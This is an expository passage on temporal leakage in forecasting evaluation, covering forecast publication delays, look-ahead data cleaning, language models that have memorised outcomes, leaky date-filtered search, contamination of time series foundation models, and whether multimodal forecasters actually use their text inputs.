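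The rates also changed over the years. The noon run from the European weather centre ECMWF used to come out at about 17:47 UTC, after the intraday gate in both seasons. In late 2024 the delay shortened, and the run began to come out before the winter gate. The study's winter leakage rate for this model, 57.0%, is an average over both periods, so it doesn't match the rate in either. ICON's 06:00 run began to come out later, and in 2026 it missed the summer day-ahead gate almost every day. A rule that assumes a fixed delay can therefore start leaking without any change to the modeller's code.

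A live trading system cannot use a run before it is published, but a training set reconstructed from past data can include runs that were still unpublished when the forecast was due. A model trained on such data receives older runs in live use than it did in training, and it may perform worse for no obvious reason.

Records of past outcomes can also change. Alfalah downloaded the same series in June and October 2026 and compared the copies. Wind generation had changed on each of the last 32 days before the first download, by a median of 0.9% among the changed values. Demand had changed by 0.2–0.3% over the same days, while auction prices had not changed. The vendor overwrites old generation and demand figures, so nobody can recover the first values from its archive. The comparison also misses any revisions made before the June download, including those in the first hours after publication.

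### Cleaning steps that read ahead

Even if every raw value was public and final on its date, preparing the data can introduce later information. Hossain and Gani (2026) studied this problem in *Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends*. Using satellite records, they asked how early in the season a classifier can tell whether a meltwater lake on the Greenland Ice Sheet will drain rapidly, drain slowly, refreeze or disappear under snow. No feature dated day t could therefore depend on anything after day t, a condition that three common preparation steps break.

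Filling a gap using the readings on both sides can leak later information into a forecast's inputs. Suppose a satellite records 80% water on 1 July, clouds then hide the lake, and the next reading is 0% on 9 July. Linear interpolation fills in 40% for 5 July, but that value depends on the 9 July reading, so it wasn't available on 5 July. Hossain and Gani instead carry the last reading forward, which keeps the value at 80% until 9 July.

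An average over w days centred on day t covers the days from t − w/2 to t + w/2. With the study's 12-day window, a value dated two days before a lake drains includes several days after the event. A trailing average covers t − w + 1 to t, so it uses no later data, but it responds to a sudden change about six days later than the centred average.

Modellers often rescale a series by subtracting its average over the season. Suppose two lakes start at 80% water. One stays there, while the other empties midway through the season and so averages 40%. Subtracting the averages gives first-day values of 0 and 40, so a model can distinguish the lakes before the second one empties. Hossain and Gani rescale each day's value using only the days up to that point.

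They compared the conventional steps with the backward-looking ones on 1,000 lakes that experts had labelled, 250 for each outcome. For each of 14 cut-off dates from 1 May to 31 December, they trained a classifier on the data up to that date. They scored each classifier by macro-recall, the share of each outcome's lakes it classified correctly, averaged over the four outcomes.

The conventional steps were never ahead by more than 1.3 percentage points. In mid-May they were behind by 3.4 points with random splits and by up to 2.6 points when the test lakes came from a drainage basin not used in training. The choice of steps did not change when the classifier first reached the study's accuracy target for any outcome.

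Trailing windows also change how noise and delay enter the features, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of leakage. With data up to 31 December, when no later data remained to read ahead to, the backward-looking version still scored 94.9%, against 94.4% for the other version. The benefit of reading ahead may therefore be somewhat larger or smaller than the net difference. A 12-day window is also short compared with a melt season, and longer windows could leak more.

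According to Hossain and Gani, the conventional steps become leakage when someone claims that a model could have predicted the outcome by a certain date, but they are not errors in a map of what happened last season.

### Why a leak can lower accuracy

It would be natural to expect leaked inputs to look better than legitimate ones. Alfalah tested this by comparing the vendor's forecasts with measured wind output, solar output and demand. The apparent gain from the naive rule is

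G = (MAE of the correctly selected runs − MAE of the naively selected runs) / MAE of the correctly selected runs

A positive G means the naively selected runs look more accurate. G ranged from −9% to +24% against the finalisation rule, across variables, weather models, gates and seasons. The table gives some of the results for January 2024 to May 2026.

| Quantity forecast | Weather model | Gate | G, all days | G, summer |
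| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand | GFS | Day-ahead | 17.9% | 24.0% |
| Demand | ICON | Day-ahead | 13.5% | 24.2% |
| Wind | ECMWF, 06:00 and 18:00 runs | Day-ahead | 11.4% | 9.2% |
| Solar | GFS | Day-ahead | 0.6% | −0.3% |
| Wind | ICON | Day-ahead | 0.0% | −0.2% |
| Demand | GFS | Intraday | −4.6% | −8.6% |

These figures describe the accuracy of the inputs. The study did not measure how much the leak would change the accuracy of a price model that used those inputs.

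Newer weather information explains the gain for ECMWF wind, since a wind forecast loses 25–35% of its accuracy when it is a day older. Demand forecasts lose only 1.5–3% per day, so six hours of extra age cannot explain a gain of 18%. Alfalah therefore scored each run separately. For GFS, the runs issued on the day before delivery had these errors:

- 00:00 run: 920 MW
- 06:00 run: 751 MW
- 12:00 run: 787 MW
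- 18:00 run: 851 MW

The other two weather models showed the same daily pattern, which suggests that the pattern comes from the vendor's processing of demand forecasts, but the study does not establish the cause. At the day-ahead gate, the naive rule happens to select the best run of the day, while the finalisation rule selects the worst. The 18% gap between 920 and 751 MW is about the size of the whole apparent gain. At the intraday gate in summer, the naive rule selects the 12:00 run, while the finalisation rule falls back to the more accurate 06:00 run.

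For demand, however, the vendor had usually published the 12:00 run about an hour before the summer intraday gate, and only its final values came later, so the negative result is not a case of an unpublished run. The solar result for GFS in summer is a better example of an unpublished run that brought no benefit. The naive rule looked ahead on nearly all of those days, and the apparent gain was −0.3%.

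A short calculation shows when a changed input helps. Let e be the error of the legitimate forecast and D the change that the leaked input makes to that forecast. The new error is e − D, and its average square is

E[(e − D)²] = E[e²] − 2E[eD] + E[D²]

If e is the original forecast error (outcome minus forecast) and D is the change the leak makes to the forecast, the leak lowers the mean squared error only if 2E[eD] is greater than E[D²]. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, write this condition as κ > r/2, where r is the size of the change relative to the original error and κ measures how well the change lines up with that error, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the change is half as large as the error, κ must exceed 0.25. They applied the condition to forecasts of US share returns from models whose training data ran past the forecast date. On average, κ had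 to exceed about 0.14 for the leak to improve the forecasts, but it was −0.01.

In theory, extra information cannot make the best possible forecast worse, because an ideal forecaster could ignore it. Real forecasts can still get worse, because a vendor's later run may contain a processing fault or a fitted model may give a new input the wrong weight.

Macroeconomic tests give similarly mixed results. When Croushore and Stark forecast average output growth over the next four quarters, the error over the full period was 2.38 points with the data available at the time and 2.40 with revised data. They suggest this may be because the model's errors are large compared with the revisions. Within separate five-year periods, however, the two errors differed by around 0.2 points.

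In *Forecasting in the Fog*, Agyekum and Obese (2026) ran eight models of US inflation on both real-time and revised data. At a three-month horizon, all eight had slightly lower errors with revised data. At twelve months, a method that combines many small decision trees did better with real-time data (an error of 1.30 points, against 1.45 with revised data), while a linear regression on the same predictors did worse with real-time data (2.17 against 1.78). None of the 23 usable comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. The regression's result also needs caution because the study's largest revision to annual GDP growth was 15.1 points, which looks more like a change in the index's base year than new information about the economy.

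A dataset can therefore contain leakage even when the model's score is unremarkable. In a check of whether a model uses its covariates, a leak might hide a real benefit. A modeller who supplied the 12:00 demand run at the summer intraday gate could underestimate how much the legitimate 06:00 run would contribute.

### Auditing the timestamps

Since accuracy is an unreliable guide, Alfalah proposes an audit that needs neither prices nor a forecasting model:

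1. Store the publication and finalisation times of every run. If the vendor does not supply them, query its service regularly and record when each run appears.
2. Define gates in the market's local time, and convert them to UTC separately for each delivery day.
3. State the action margin, and report how the selected runs change with other margins.
4. Select runs by the finalisation rule, then repeat the analysis with the publication rule. Where the two select different runs, report how much the results differ.
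5. Recompute the delays periodically and track the age of the selected runs.
6. Treat measured outcomes separately. Either use them only after a long delay or keep the first-published values from the start of data collection.
7. From now on, save the latest available forecasts shortly before each gate, including their values.
8. Report these choices, together with the share of days on which the naive rule would have selected a different run.

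The first six steps mostly limit the errors caused by an incomplete archive. Only the seventh shows exactly what a trader could have seen, and it works only for future data.

The audit also depends on the recorded publication times being right. Alfalah checked this on one evening by querying the vendor's service every minute. Three new runs appeared 1, 9 and 36 seconds after their recorded times, and none appeared early. This is evidence that the recorded times are right, but the sample is small. An audit of publication times also wouldn't detect leaks from a centred average or an interpolated gap, because the modeller's own code introduces them after the data have arrived.

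## Outcomes a pretrained model has already seen or can look up

An audit of timestamps covers only the inputs a modeller supplies. A pretrained model's weights also hold information from its training data, which may include the outcome if those data run past the forecast origin. Suppose a modeller gives a language model a headline from 28 July 2020 and asks whether the company's share price will rise the next day. The headline was public in time, but the model's training text may include later reports of the next day's price. A search tool can cause the same problem by returning pages written after the forecast was due.

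A pretrained model's training data may include the outcomes it is asked to forecast, which complicates any check of whether the model uses the text it receives. If headlines improve the forecasts, the model may be drawing a sensible conclusion from the news, or the headline may only identify an event whose outcome was in the training data.

### The date-only recall test

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, propose a test for leakage through the weights. The June 2026 revision of their paper applies it to Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta whose training data end in December 2023. The test has five steps:

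1. Give the model the text and ask for a forecast F. For headlines, "good" counts as +1, "neutral" as 0 and "bad" as −1.
2. In a separate prompt, give only the company's name, its ticker and the date of the outcome. Ask whether the share price went up or down that day, and allow the answer "unknown".
3. Read off the probability that the model assigns to each answer. The recall score, which Gao and colleagues call lookahead propensity, is LAP = P(up) + P(down).
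4. Regress the actual outcome Y on the forecast, the recall score and their product: Y = β₁F + β₂LAP + β₃(F × LAP) + error.
5. Repeat the test on outcomes from after the training cutoff.

The second prompt contains no news, so a confident answer must come from training. On 28 July 2020, for example, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and its shares traded up about 318% the next day. The model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999 when given only Kodak's name, its ticker and the date 29 July 2020.

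A high LAP shows that the model strongly favors one direction, but that direction may be wrong. Gao and colleagues therefore checked whether P(up) − P(down) predicts returns by itself. It did in the half of the sample with higher LAP (t = 3.59; values above about 2 are conventionally significant), but not in the other half (t = −0.33).

To see why a positive β₃ signals contamination, write the outcome as Y = μ + ε, where μ is the part that the text makes predictable and ε is the surprise. A contaminated forecast is

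F = μ + γLε

Here L is how much of the outcome the model has memorised, which LAP is meant to measure, and γ is how strongly that memory enters the forecast. Among cases with the same L, the slope of Y on F is

slope = (σ²(μ) + γL σ²(ε)) / (σ²(μ) + γ²L² σ²(ε))

where σ² is a variance. If γ is 0, the slope is 1 at every L, so β₃ is 0. If γ is between 0 and 1, the slope is above 1 wherever L is positive, because γL is then larger than its square. The forecast is then more strongly related to the outcome on dates that the model remembers, and β₃ should be positive.

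Gao and colleagues ran the test on two tasks. The first was to predict next-day share returns from Bloomberg headlines. The second was to predict capital spending two quarters later, as a percentage of assets, from the first 1,000 words of earnings-call transcripts.

| | Share returns | Capital spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observations before the cutoff | 91,357 | 106,994 |
| Average LAP | 0.414 | 0.028 |
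| β₃ | 0.162 (t = 3.64) | 0.512 (t = 2.01) |
| Increase in the forecast's effect per standard deviation of LAP | 32% | 12% |
| Observations after the cutoff | 7,568 | 6,744 |
| t-statistic of β₃ after the cutoff | 1.06 | 1.35 |

A forecast one step more favourable was associated with a return 0.14 percentage points higher when LAP was 0 and 0.30 points higher when LAP was 1. Memory was not the only source of predictive power, since headline forecasts still predicted returns after the cutoff, with a coefficient of 0.436 compared with 0.209 before it.

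### What the recall test could miss

LAP almost vanished after the cutoff, staying below 0.0001 for every headline in 2024. This is strong evidence that it reflects exposure during training. The change in β₃ is weaker evidence. Gao and colleagues interpret its loss of significance as confirmation that memory caused the earlier result, but the later samples are also much smaller. Multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of LAP gives an effect of 0.067 percentage points for returns before the cutoff and 0.058 after it. For capital spending, the effect is 0.065 before and 0.091 after. The interaction did not disappear on this scale, but the later estimates are too imprecise to show that it persisted.

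Memory of the outcomes cannot explain an interaction after the cutoff. The interaction may arise because LAP partly tracks how much attention a company gets. If news about prominent companies moves their shares more, the label "good" will be associated with larger returns where LAP is high, even if the model remembers nothing. Gao and colleagues expect the post-cutoff test to help detect such confounding, but these samples cannot rule it out.

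The recall signal also predicted capital spending after the cutoff (t = 2.98), even though the training data could not have contained those figures. That regression compared companies within broad industries, so the signal may reflect general information about which companies invest heavily.

The proof assumes that LAP is independent of μ and ε, and that surprises are equally variable at every level of LAP. The Kodak example gives reason to doubt this, because large surprises attract more coverage and should be easier to recall.

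The proof also assumes that the slope does not fall as LAP rises. If the surprise has eight times the variance of the predictable part, the slope is 1 when γL = 0, rises to 2 at 0.25, and falls back to 1.67 at 0.5 and to 1 at 1. A forecast that copies the outcome perfectly then has the same slope as an uncontaminated one, which is why the proof excludes γ = 1 and why the test could miss severe contamination. Gao and colleagues suggest checking the assumption by estimating the slope separately within bands of LAP.

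A model might also answer "unknown" when given only a date but reproduce the outcome once a headline identifies the event. LAP would then be low in the cases where the leak occurs. Even when the test works as intended, it detects contamination but does not estimate the size of γ.

### Pages that reveal the answer

Researchers often test language-model forecasters on resolved questions and use a search engine's date filter to exclude pages from after a cutoff date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this filter on about 390 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. They set the cutoff to each question's opening date, retrieved roughly 100 pages per question and used a language model to rate how much each page revealed. At least one page contained major information from after the cutoff for 71% of questions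 on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, and at least one gave the answer directly for 41% and 55%, respectively.

They describe four ways in which later information gets through:

- Someone updates an old page. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- A sidebar shows new headlines. A 2016 article about North Korea appeared beside a snippet about a missile launch in December 2023.
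- The page states the wrong date. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
- A later page omits an event. A timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 listed no war, which suggests the answer to a question about whether one would start by 2024.

A search engine's choice of pages can leak later information even if every page is old. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows a search for "October 7" restricted to dates before 2022. The results prominently featured conflict in the Middle East, although the date became associated with the Israel–Hamas war only in 2023. A similar search for "June 18" returned mostly neutral pages about the date.

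El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks. All 93 questions in this comparison had at least one page that gave the answer, so the average effect over all questions would probably be smaller.

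A single article published after the cutoff can greatly change a forecast. *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that supplies news to forecasting models, gives an example about the first leader to leave office by the end of 2025. The cutoff was 17 June 2025, but the search returned an article from 7 September that was labelled with an earlier date. Gemini 3.1 Pro's probability was 92% with the article and 0% without it.

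LEAF tries to remove such articles by having two language models independently check each event's authenticity and publication date, and keeps the event only if they agree. Tan and colleagues asked 47 specialists to audit 500 samples, 100 from each of five domains. Without the check, 43 samples (8.6%) contained later information, and with it 8 did (1.6%). In five of those eight, the information became public one day after the assigned date, and in the other three it became public 5, 14 and 24 days after.

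These rates are for single events, but a forecast may use many. If each of 20 events independently had a 1.6% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 28%. Many of these leaks would be harmless, such as a temperature reading published a few hours late. A drawback of the filter is that it discarded between 24% and 73% of events, depending on the domain.

### Contamination in time series foundation models

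Time series foundation models can also contain outcomes in their weights, because their developers train them on public archives that supply the benchmarks. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the use of 401 datasets across 22 models and found that only 6% had never appeared in any model's training data.

Such overlaps are hard to find by inspection. A person may recognise a leaked exam question, but time series lack an intuitive meaning and often circulate under inconsistent names, as *It's TIME* (2026) points out. Meyer and colleagues found, for example, that the dataset "Elecdemand" is part of "Australian Electricity Demand" with every value divided by 1,000.

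Low error does not show that a model has already seen a dataset, because a smooth seasonal series is easy to forecast. In *TSFMAudit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) therefore briefly trained models on the suspect dataset and tracked the error and the weights. If a model has already seen the dataset, its error should fall quickly while its weights change little. The researchers compared each model with reference models that had no time series pretraining, to allow for datasets that are easy to learn.

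They scored the methods by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and around 0 for guessing. Raw error scored 0.044 and the best version of their method scored 0.125, which is still far too low to rule out that a model was trained on a particular dataset. The labels were also imperfect, because they came from the developers' descriptions of their training data.

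A model can forecast a series it never saw more accurately if it has seen other series from the same period. Meyer and colleagues report an experiment on public transport in Madrid in which the metro series was absent from training. The mean absolute error for the metro was 439 when the bus, road and train series stopped before the test period, and 248 when they continued through it. In their own experiment, Meyer and colleagues trained a small model on seven stock indices and some unrelated series, then forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. Including the other indices' 2020 values reduced the average error from about 217 to 190 for the period up to 1 May, but made almost no difference after that.

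Having seen a series in training may have little effect when the training set is large. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared US rain gauges that were in the training files of the Chronos models with nearby gauges that were not. After adjusting for difficulty, they found no advantage for the gauges in the training files, and estimated that any advantage was at most 5–6% of the model's loss. When they deliberately added copies of series to the training data, exact copies became detectable after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model, but were never detectable in Moirai. They estimated that Chronos saw each day of the original gauge records only about once.

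This result is consistent with the Madrid experiment. The comparison gauges recorded many of the same storms as the gauges in the training files, so related series could improve predictions for both groups. Yang and colleagues measured only the additional benefit of training on a gauge's own record.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for leakage through the weights is to test only on outcomes from after the training cutoff. For comparisons of several models, Meyer and colleagues recommend using the latest cutoff among them, which also prevents leakage from related series. This restriction leaves a short test period. In the recall test, the number of headlines fell from 91,357 to 7,568. The period also can't be used to test a newer model that has trained on it. Testing after the cutoff doesn't prevent leakage through search, since all the questions El Lahib and colleagues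 used to measure the effect of leaked pages came from after the model's cutoff.

Scores before and after a cutoff can also differ because one period is easier to forecast. Yang and colleagues found that rainfall after June 2024 was easier for Chronos, by about twice the difference they were trying to measure. Tan and colleagues report that language models performed on average 147% better on share-price trends in data from before their cutoffs, but some of that gap may come from the change of period.

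Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, compared forecast errors before and after June 2024 on 120 series of search trends. The scaled error (MASE) rose from 0.514 to 0.594 for Gemini-2.0-Flash and from 0.606 to 0.681 for DeepSeek-V3. It rose by less than 2% for two time series models whose documented training data excluded these series. The later period was therefore not much harder in general, which makes memory a more likely explanation for the language models' larger errors.

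Another remedy is to train models only on text from before each forecast date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve such models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. In its test on share returns, models whose training covered the outcome period gained an extra 0.264 percentage points per standard deviation of their signal. But Chen and colleagues found no average benefit from future training data in their return forecasts. The size and direction of the effect seem to depend on the setup.

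Dated models are expensive to train and tend to be small. Those in *DatedGPT* have 1.3 billion parameters, while the Llama model in the recall test has 70 billion. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that restricting training data by date limits performance. The performance gap may be narrowing for some uses. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports that portfolios built with dated models of up to 4 billion parameters performed close to those built with models trained on later text. But a result from a small dated model does not show how much of a larger model's score comes from memory.

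Masking names and dates takes far fewer resources and works with any model, but it is the least reliable remedy because the remaining text may still identify the event. For example, few companies other than Kodak received a government loan in July 2020 to make drug ingredients. Masking also removes information a forecaster could legitimately use, such as the company's size or the state of the economy at the time, so a lower score after masking does not prove the original score came from memory. Gao and colleagues recommend rerunning the recall test to check whether masking worked.

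El Lahib and colleagues recommend replacing live search results with web pages saved before the cutoff, though they did not test this. The contents of saved pages don't change, but the model can use only pages that someone happened to save. If a live search engine chooses among the saved pages, its ranking can still reflect later events.

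## The difference between an informative input and an input the model uses

Suppose a modeller has closed every leak, so all the inputs were public at the forecast origin and the outcomes came after the model's training. If adding a covariate then lowers the error, the covariate may still contain no new information about the target, and the model may have improved for a reason unrelated to the covariate's values. Whether an input is informative depends on the data, but one model may use it and another may not.

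### Predictive dependence

A perfect forecaster who knew the target's whole past would assign a probability to each possible future value. A covariate is informative if knowing its past as well would change those probabilities. This property is *predictive dependence*:

P( Y(t+h) | Y(≤t), X(≤t) ) ≠ P( Y(t+h) | Y(≤t) )

Y(≤t) and X(≤t) stand for all the values of Y and X that a forecaster could know at time t, so a wind forecast already published for tomorrow belongs to X(≤t).

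The idea goes back to Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*. In the notation used here, his definition is that X causes Y if

σ²(Y | U) < σ²(Y | U − X)

where σ² is the variance of the best forecast's error, U is all the information in the universe up to the previous period, and U − X is the same information without X. Nobody has U, so in practice Granger replaced it with a stated list of series. Any answer then holds only relative to that list.

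Granger's condition compares forecast errors, and he expected economists to test it with linear forecasts. *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality* (Chamberlain, 1982) restates the condition in terms of conditional independence, because definitions based on linear forecasts are not adequate for discrete data. For example, let X be a series of fair coin flips recorded as +1 or −1, and let Y(t+1) = X(t) × X(t−1). The two flips together determine Y(t+1) exactly, but neither flip alone is correlated with it, so a linear regression on past flips does not help predict it.

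Comparing whole distributions also detects inputs that affect only the spread of outcomes. Suppose Y(t+1) = X(t) × Z, where X(t) is 1 or 3 and Z is an independent standard normal variable. The range that contains Y(t+1) 95% of the time is ±1.96 when X(t) is 1 and ±5.88 when X(t) is 3. The best single-number forecast is 0 in both cases, so knowing X(t) cannot reduce the mean absolute error, and a check based only on that error would miss the difference in spread.

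### Same-period relations, correlation and causation

Granger separately defined an *instantaneous* relation, in which X's current value improves the estimate of Y's current value. The two banks' returns discussed earlier have this relation but no predictive dependence. Granger suspected that many instantaneous relations in economics would disappear if people recorded the data more often.

Correlation can mislead in both directions. In the coin-flip example, dependence is perfect but correlation is zero. Conversely, suppose X is a copy of a share index that moves little from day to day. Today's X then correlates almost perfectly with tomorrow's index but adds no information, because the forecaster already has today's index.

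Inputs can also duplicate each other. Granger imagined a series A that affects the target one period later, and two noisy measurements of A. If A is unpredictable from its own past, and A and every noise term have a variance of 1, the error variance of the best forecast is

- 2 with neither measurement
- 1.5 with one
- 1.33 with both

By Granger's definition, each measurement counts as a cause when the list of series contains both, because leaving out either one raises the error variance from 1.33 to 1.5. Granger wrote that neither would count, which is right for two exact copies of A. Leaving out one copy doesn't change the error variance, but leaving out both raises it from 1 to 2. A modeller who removes inputs one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither copy matters.

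Predictive dependence does not establish causation, although Granger called it causality. A weather forecast helps predict wind power but does not cause it. Hendry (2017), in *Granger Causality*, objects to the common practice of adding past values of one series to a model of another and treating a significant coefficient as evidence of a cause. The added series may be only a proxy for a third one that the model omits. Forecasters often don't need to establish a cause, and Hendry accepts that such a test may point to better forecasts if the world does not change.

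The distinction matters when someone uses a forecasting model to plan an action, such as setting a price. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, simulated series in which raising X by one unit raises Y by exactly one unit. In half of the histories, a third series, hidden from the model, drove both X and Y. In the other half, X varied independently of it. Bai then raised the planned value of X and recorded the immediate change in each model's forecast. This change would be the same for both kinds of history if a model had isolated the effect of X, but the hidden series inflated it by an average of 0.77 for Chronos-2 and 0.95 for TimesFM-2.5, a foundation model from Google.

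Some of this inflation is appropriate in a forecast, because a high X is a sign that the hidden series is high. But it is an error for someone predicting the effect of setting X, because setting X does not change the hidden series.

### Model response and accuracy gain

Two quantities describe what a model does with an input. The *model response* is the change in its forecast when one input changes and all the others stay fixed:

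response = f(z, x + δ) − f(z, x)

Here f is the fitted model, x is the covariate's value, δ is the change made to it, and z stands for all the other inputs. Measuring the response does not require any outcomes. The *accuracy gain* requires outcomes and a second version of the model that lacks the covariate:

gain = (MAE without X − MAE with X) / MAE without X

A response and a gain can each occur without the other. If X is random noise and the model adds half of it to every forecast, the response is large and the gain is negative. If instead the model's forecasts are always 2 units too low, and the component that processes X adds 2 to each of them whatever X is, the error falls to zero. This improvement is real, but the response is zero because the correction does not depend on X's value.

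Combining the two distinctions gives four cases:

| | The model uses X | The model does not use X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X is informative | A wind-power model raises its forecast when the weather forecast predicts stronger wind. | X leads Y by a day, but the software discards X. |
| X is not informative | X duplicates Y's past, and the model puts half its weight on each column. | X is random noise, and the model gives it a weight of zero. |

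In the case of the duplicate, the model might be

Ŷ(t+1) = 0.5 Y(t) + 0.5 X(t)

Raising X alone by 10 raises the forecast by 5, so the model uses X. But X duplicates Y(t), so a model refitted without X would put all its weight on Y(t) and produce the same forecasts. A test of whether X adds information must therefore include refitting. Setting X to zero without refitting halves every forecast, which makes X look very valuable.

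Bai notes that TabPFN-TS, a foundation model that treats forecasting as regression on a table, discards covariates whose future values the user does not supply. A series that leads the target by a day would therefore appear useless if the user supplied only its past values. Moving each value one row later would fix this for a next-day forecast, because tomorrow's row would then contain today's value, which the forecaster already knows.

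Information can also get into a model without affecting its forecasts. Bai trained simple linear classifiers and regressions, known as probes, on the internal representations of Chronos-2 and another foundation model, TiRex-2. In 94–96% of cases, the probes correctly identified whether the hidden series had influenced X. They also recovered much of the variation in X's true effect (R² of 0.7 to 0.9). The models did not use this information in their forecasts.

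### Replacing the text in multimodal forecasts

Developers usually test an added input by comparing the model's error with the input switched on and off. The switch may change more than the input's values, for instance by adding parameters or turning on another input. This matters in some recent forecasting models that combine numbers with text.

In *Semantics or Structure?*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) audited three of these models on Time-MMD, a benchmark that pairs numerical series from nine domains with reports and news. TaTS supplies the encoded text to a numerical model as extra input series. MM-TSFlib adds a term computed from the text to a numerical model's output. Aurora is a pretrained foundation model that takes in the text through an attention mechanism. All three encode the text with an older language model, GPT-2 or BERT, whose weights stay fixed.

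Sridhar and colleagues left every number unchanged and replaced the text with one of five substitutes:

- an empty string;
- the same short placeholder in every row;
- text from another row in the same domain;
- text from a different domain, such as trade news in place of a weather report;
- a sentence listing the future values of the target.

They retrained TaTS and MM-TSFlib on each version of the text, so both had the chance to learn to read the future values. They combined each with eight numerical models and ran every combination with four horizons and three random seeds, for 864 runs each per condition. Aurora, which they did not retrain, had 108 runs per condition. The table gives the change in mean squared error (MSE) from the original text.

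| Text supplied | Aurora | MM-TSFlib | TaTS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | +0.02% | +0.05% | 0.00% |
| Placeholder | +0.03% | +0.16% | 0.00% |
| Another row | 0.00% | −0.01% | 0.00% |
| Another domain | −0.01% | −0.03% | 0.00% |
| Future values | +0.02% | −0.14% | 0.00% |
| Text component switched off | 0.00% | +1.87% | +7.55% |

Every substitution changed the average error by less than 0.5%. But switching off the text component raised the error of MM-TSFlib and TaTS, and their developers had offered this kind of evidence for the value of text.

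The Security domain has much larger errors than the others and supplies about 95% of each average, so the averages don't show how much the results vary between domains. MM-TSFlib had some large changes in individual domains. With one of its numerical models, the placeholder raised the error in the Economy domain by 9.1%, while text from another domain lowered it by 12.8%. Changes this erratic look more like training noise on a very small error than a sign that the model uses the text. The evidence is clearest for TaTS, where most of the changes in individual domains also round to 0.00%.

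### The column that came with the text

The gain in MM-TSFlib and TaTS came mostly from a numerical column, p, that Time-MMD supplies with the text. It contains forecasts that a language model made from the target's earlier values, and they resemble a smoothed running average. The two models blend it into their output as follows:

- TaTS: forecast = 0.5 × numerical model + 0.5 × p
- MM-TSFlib: forecast = 0.9 × numerical model + 0.1 × (text term + p)

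In both, one switch turns off the text and p together. The blend in TaTS is in the released code but not in the paper that introduced the model.

Sridhar and colleagues separated the two by setting p to zero and keeping the original text. MM-TSFlib's error rose by 1.52%, close to the 1.87% rise with both switched off. For TaTS the error rose by 20.16%, but this exaggerates the column's value because, as in the duplicate example, half of every forecast had become zero. A fairer figure is the 7.55% rise with both switched off and the numerical model restored to full weight. Changing the text had no effect, so p is the likely source of that rise.

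Since p comes from the target's own past, the target should have no predictive dependence on it, unless the language model that generated p drew on later values in its training data. The gain therefore suggests that the numerical models were not using all the predictive information in the target's past. Accuracy gain measures improvement over a particular fitted model, whereas predictive dependence is defined relative to the best possible forecast.

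Sridhar and colleagues also found a programming error that had kept part of TaTS's text component at its random starting values throughout training. They corrected it before running the audit, so the error does not explain the result.

Aurora does not use p. In the audit, switching off its text component left the error exactly unchanged in all nine domains, so there was no gain to explain. The switch may not have worked in those runs, because giving the model an empty string did change the error slightly. The substitutions do not depend on the switch. Sridhar and colleagues also found that Aurora's attention to its ten internal summaries of the text was almost perfectly even (0.975 on a scale where 1 is exactly even), whatever the text was.

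The most surprising result is that stating the future values did not help. Sridhar and colleagues attribute this partly to how GPT-2 and BERT process numbers. Both split a number such as 12.4 into fragments, and the resulting encoding does not reliably preserve its size. The models may therefore have been unable to read the future values even if they were sensitive to the text. The researchers therefore rely mainly on the other four substitutions, and suggest that a sentence such as "a sharp rise is expected" would be a better test.

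### Text collapse and a proposed remedy

These results leave open whether the text was uninformative or the models failed to use it. Sridhar and colleagues found that the encodings of consecutive texts were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for BERT (1 means the same direction). A model given only these encodings therefore receives little information about how the texts differ.

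Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Text Actually Help?*, blame the way the models learn. They call it *text collapse* when a text component produces nearly the same output for every input. They measure it with the effective rank, which is 1 if all the variation in the outputs lies along one direction and higher if it is spread over several. Averaged over the nine domains, the effective rank for MM-TSFlib was 1.05 with one numerical model and 1.12 with the other. For TaTS it was 1.28 with each.

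They say the collapse happens because a series' own past usually predicts its future well, so training reduces the error fastest by adjusting the numerical component. In one example with MM-TSFlib, the training signal reaching the text component fell within 500 steps to about 1% of the signal reaching the numerical component. They argue that poor data cannot be the cause, because the collapse occurs in every domain of Time-MMD. This argument is weak because all the domains come from the same benchmark and could share a fault.

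Their proposed remedy, REST-TS, gives the text component a separate task:

1. A slowly updated copy of the numerical model makes a forecast from the numbers alone.
2. Subtracting this forecast from the outcome leaves a residual.
3. A filter splits the residual into a slow trend, rapid noise and the remainder, which they call events.
4. The text component learns to predict the trend and the events, while the combined model learns to predict the target as usual.

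This is close to predictive dependence, because it rewards the text for explaining what the numbers did not. But the residual comes from an imperfect model, so text that only restates recent numbers could also get some of the reward.

REST-TS had a lower error than the same numerical model without text in 35 of 36 comparisons across four numerical models and nine domains. It beat both MM-TSFlib and TaTS in 32 of them. The average effective rank rose to 1.86 with one numerical model and 2.11 with another. Removing the text also changed the forecasts more than in the older models.

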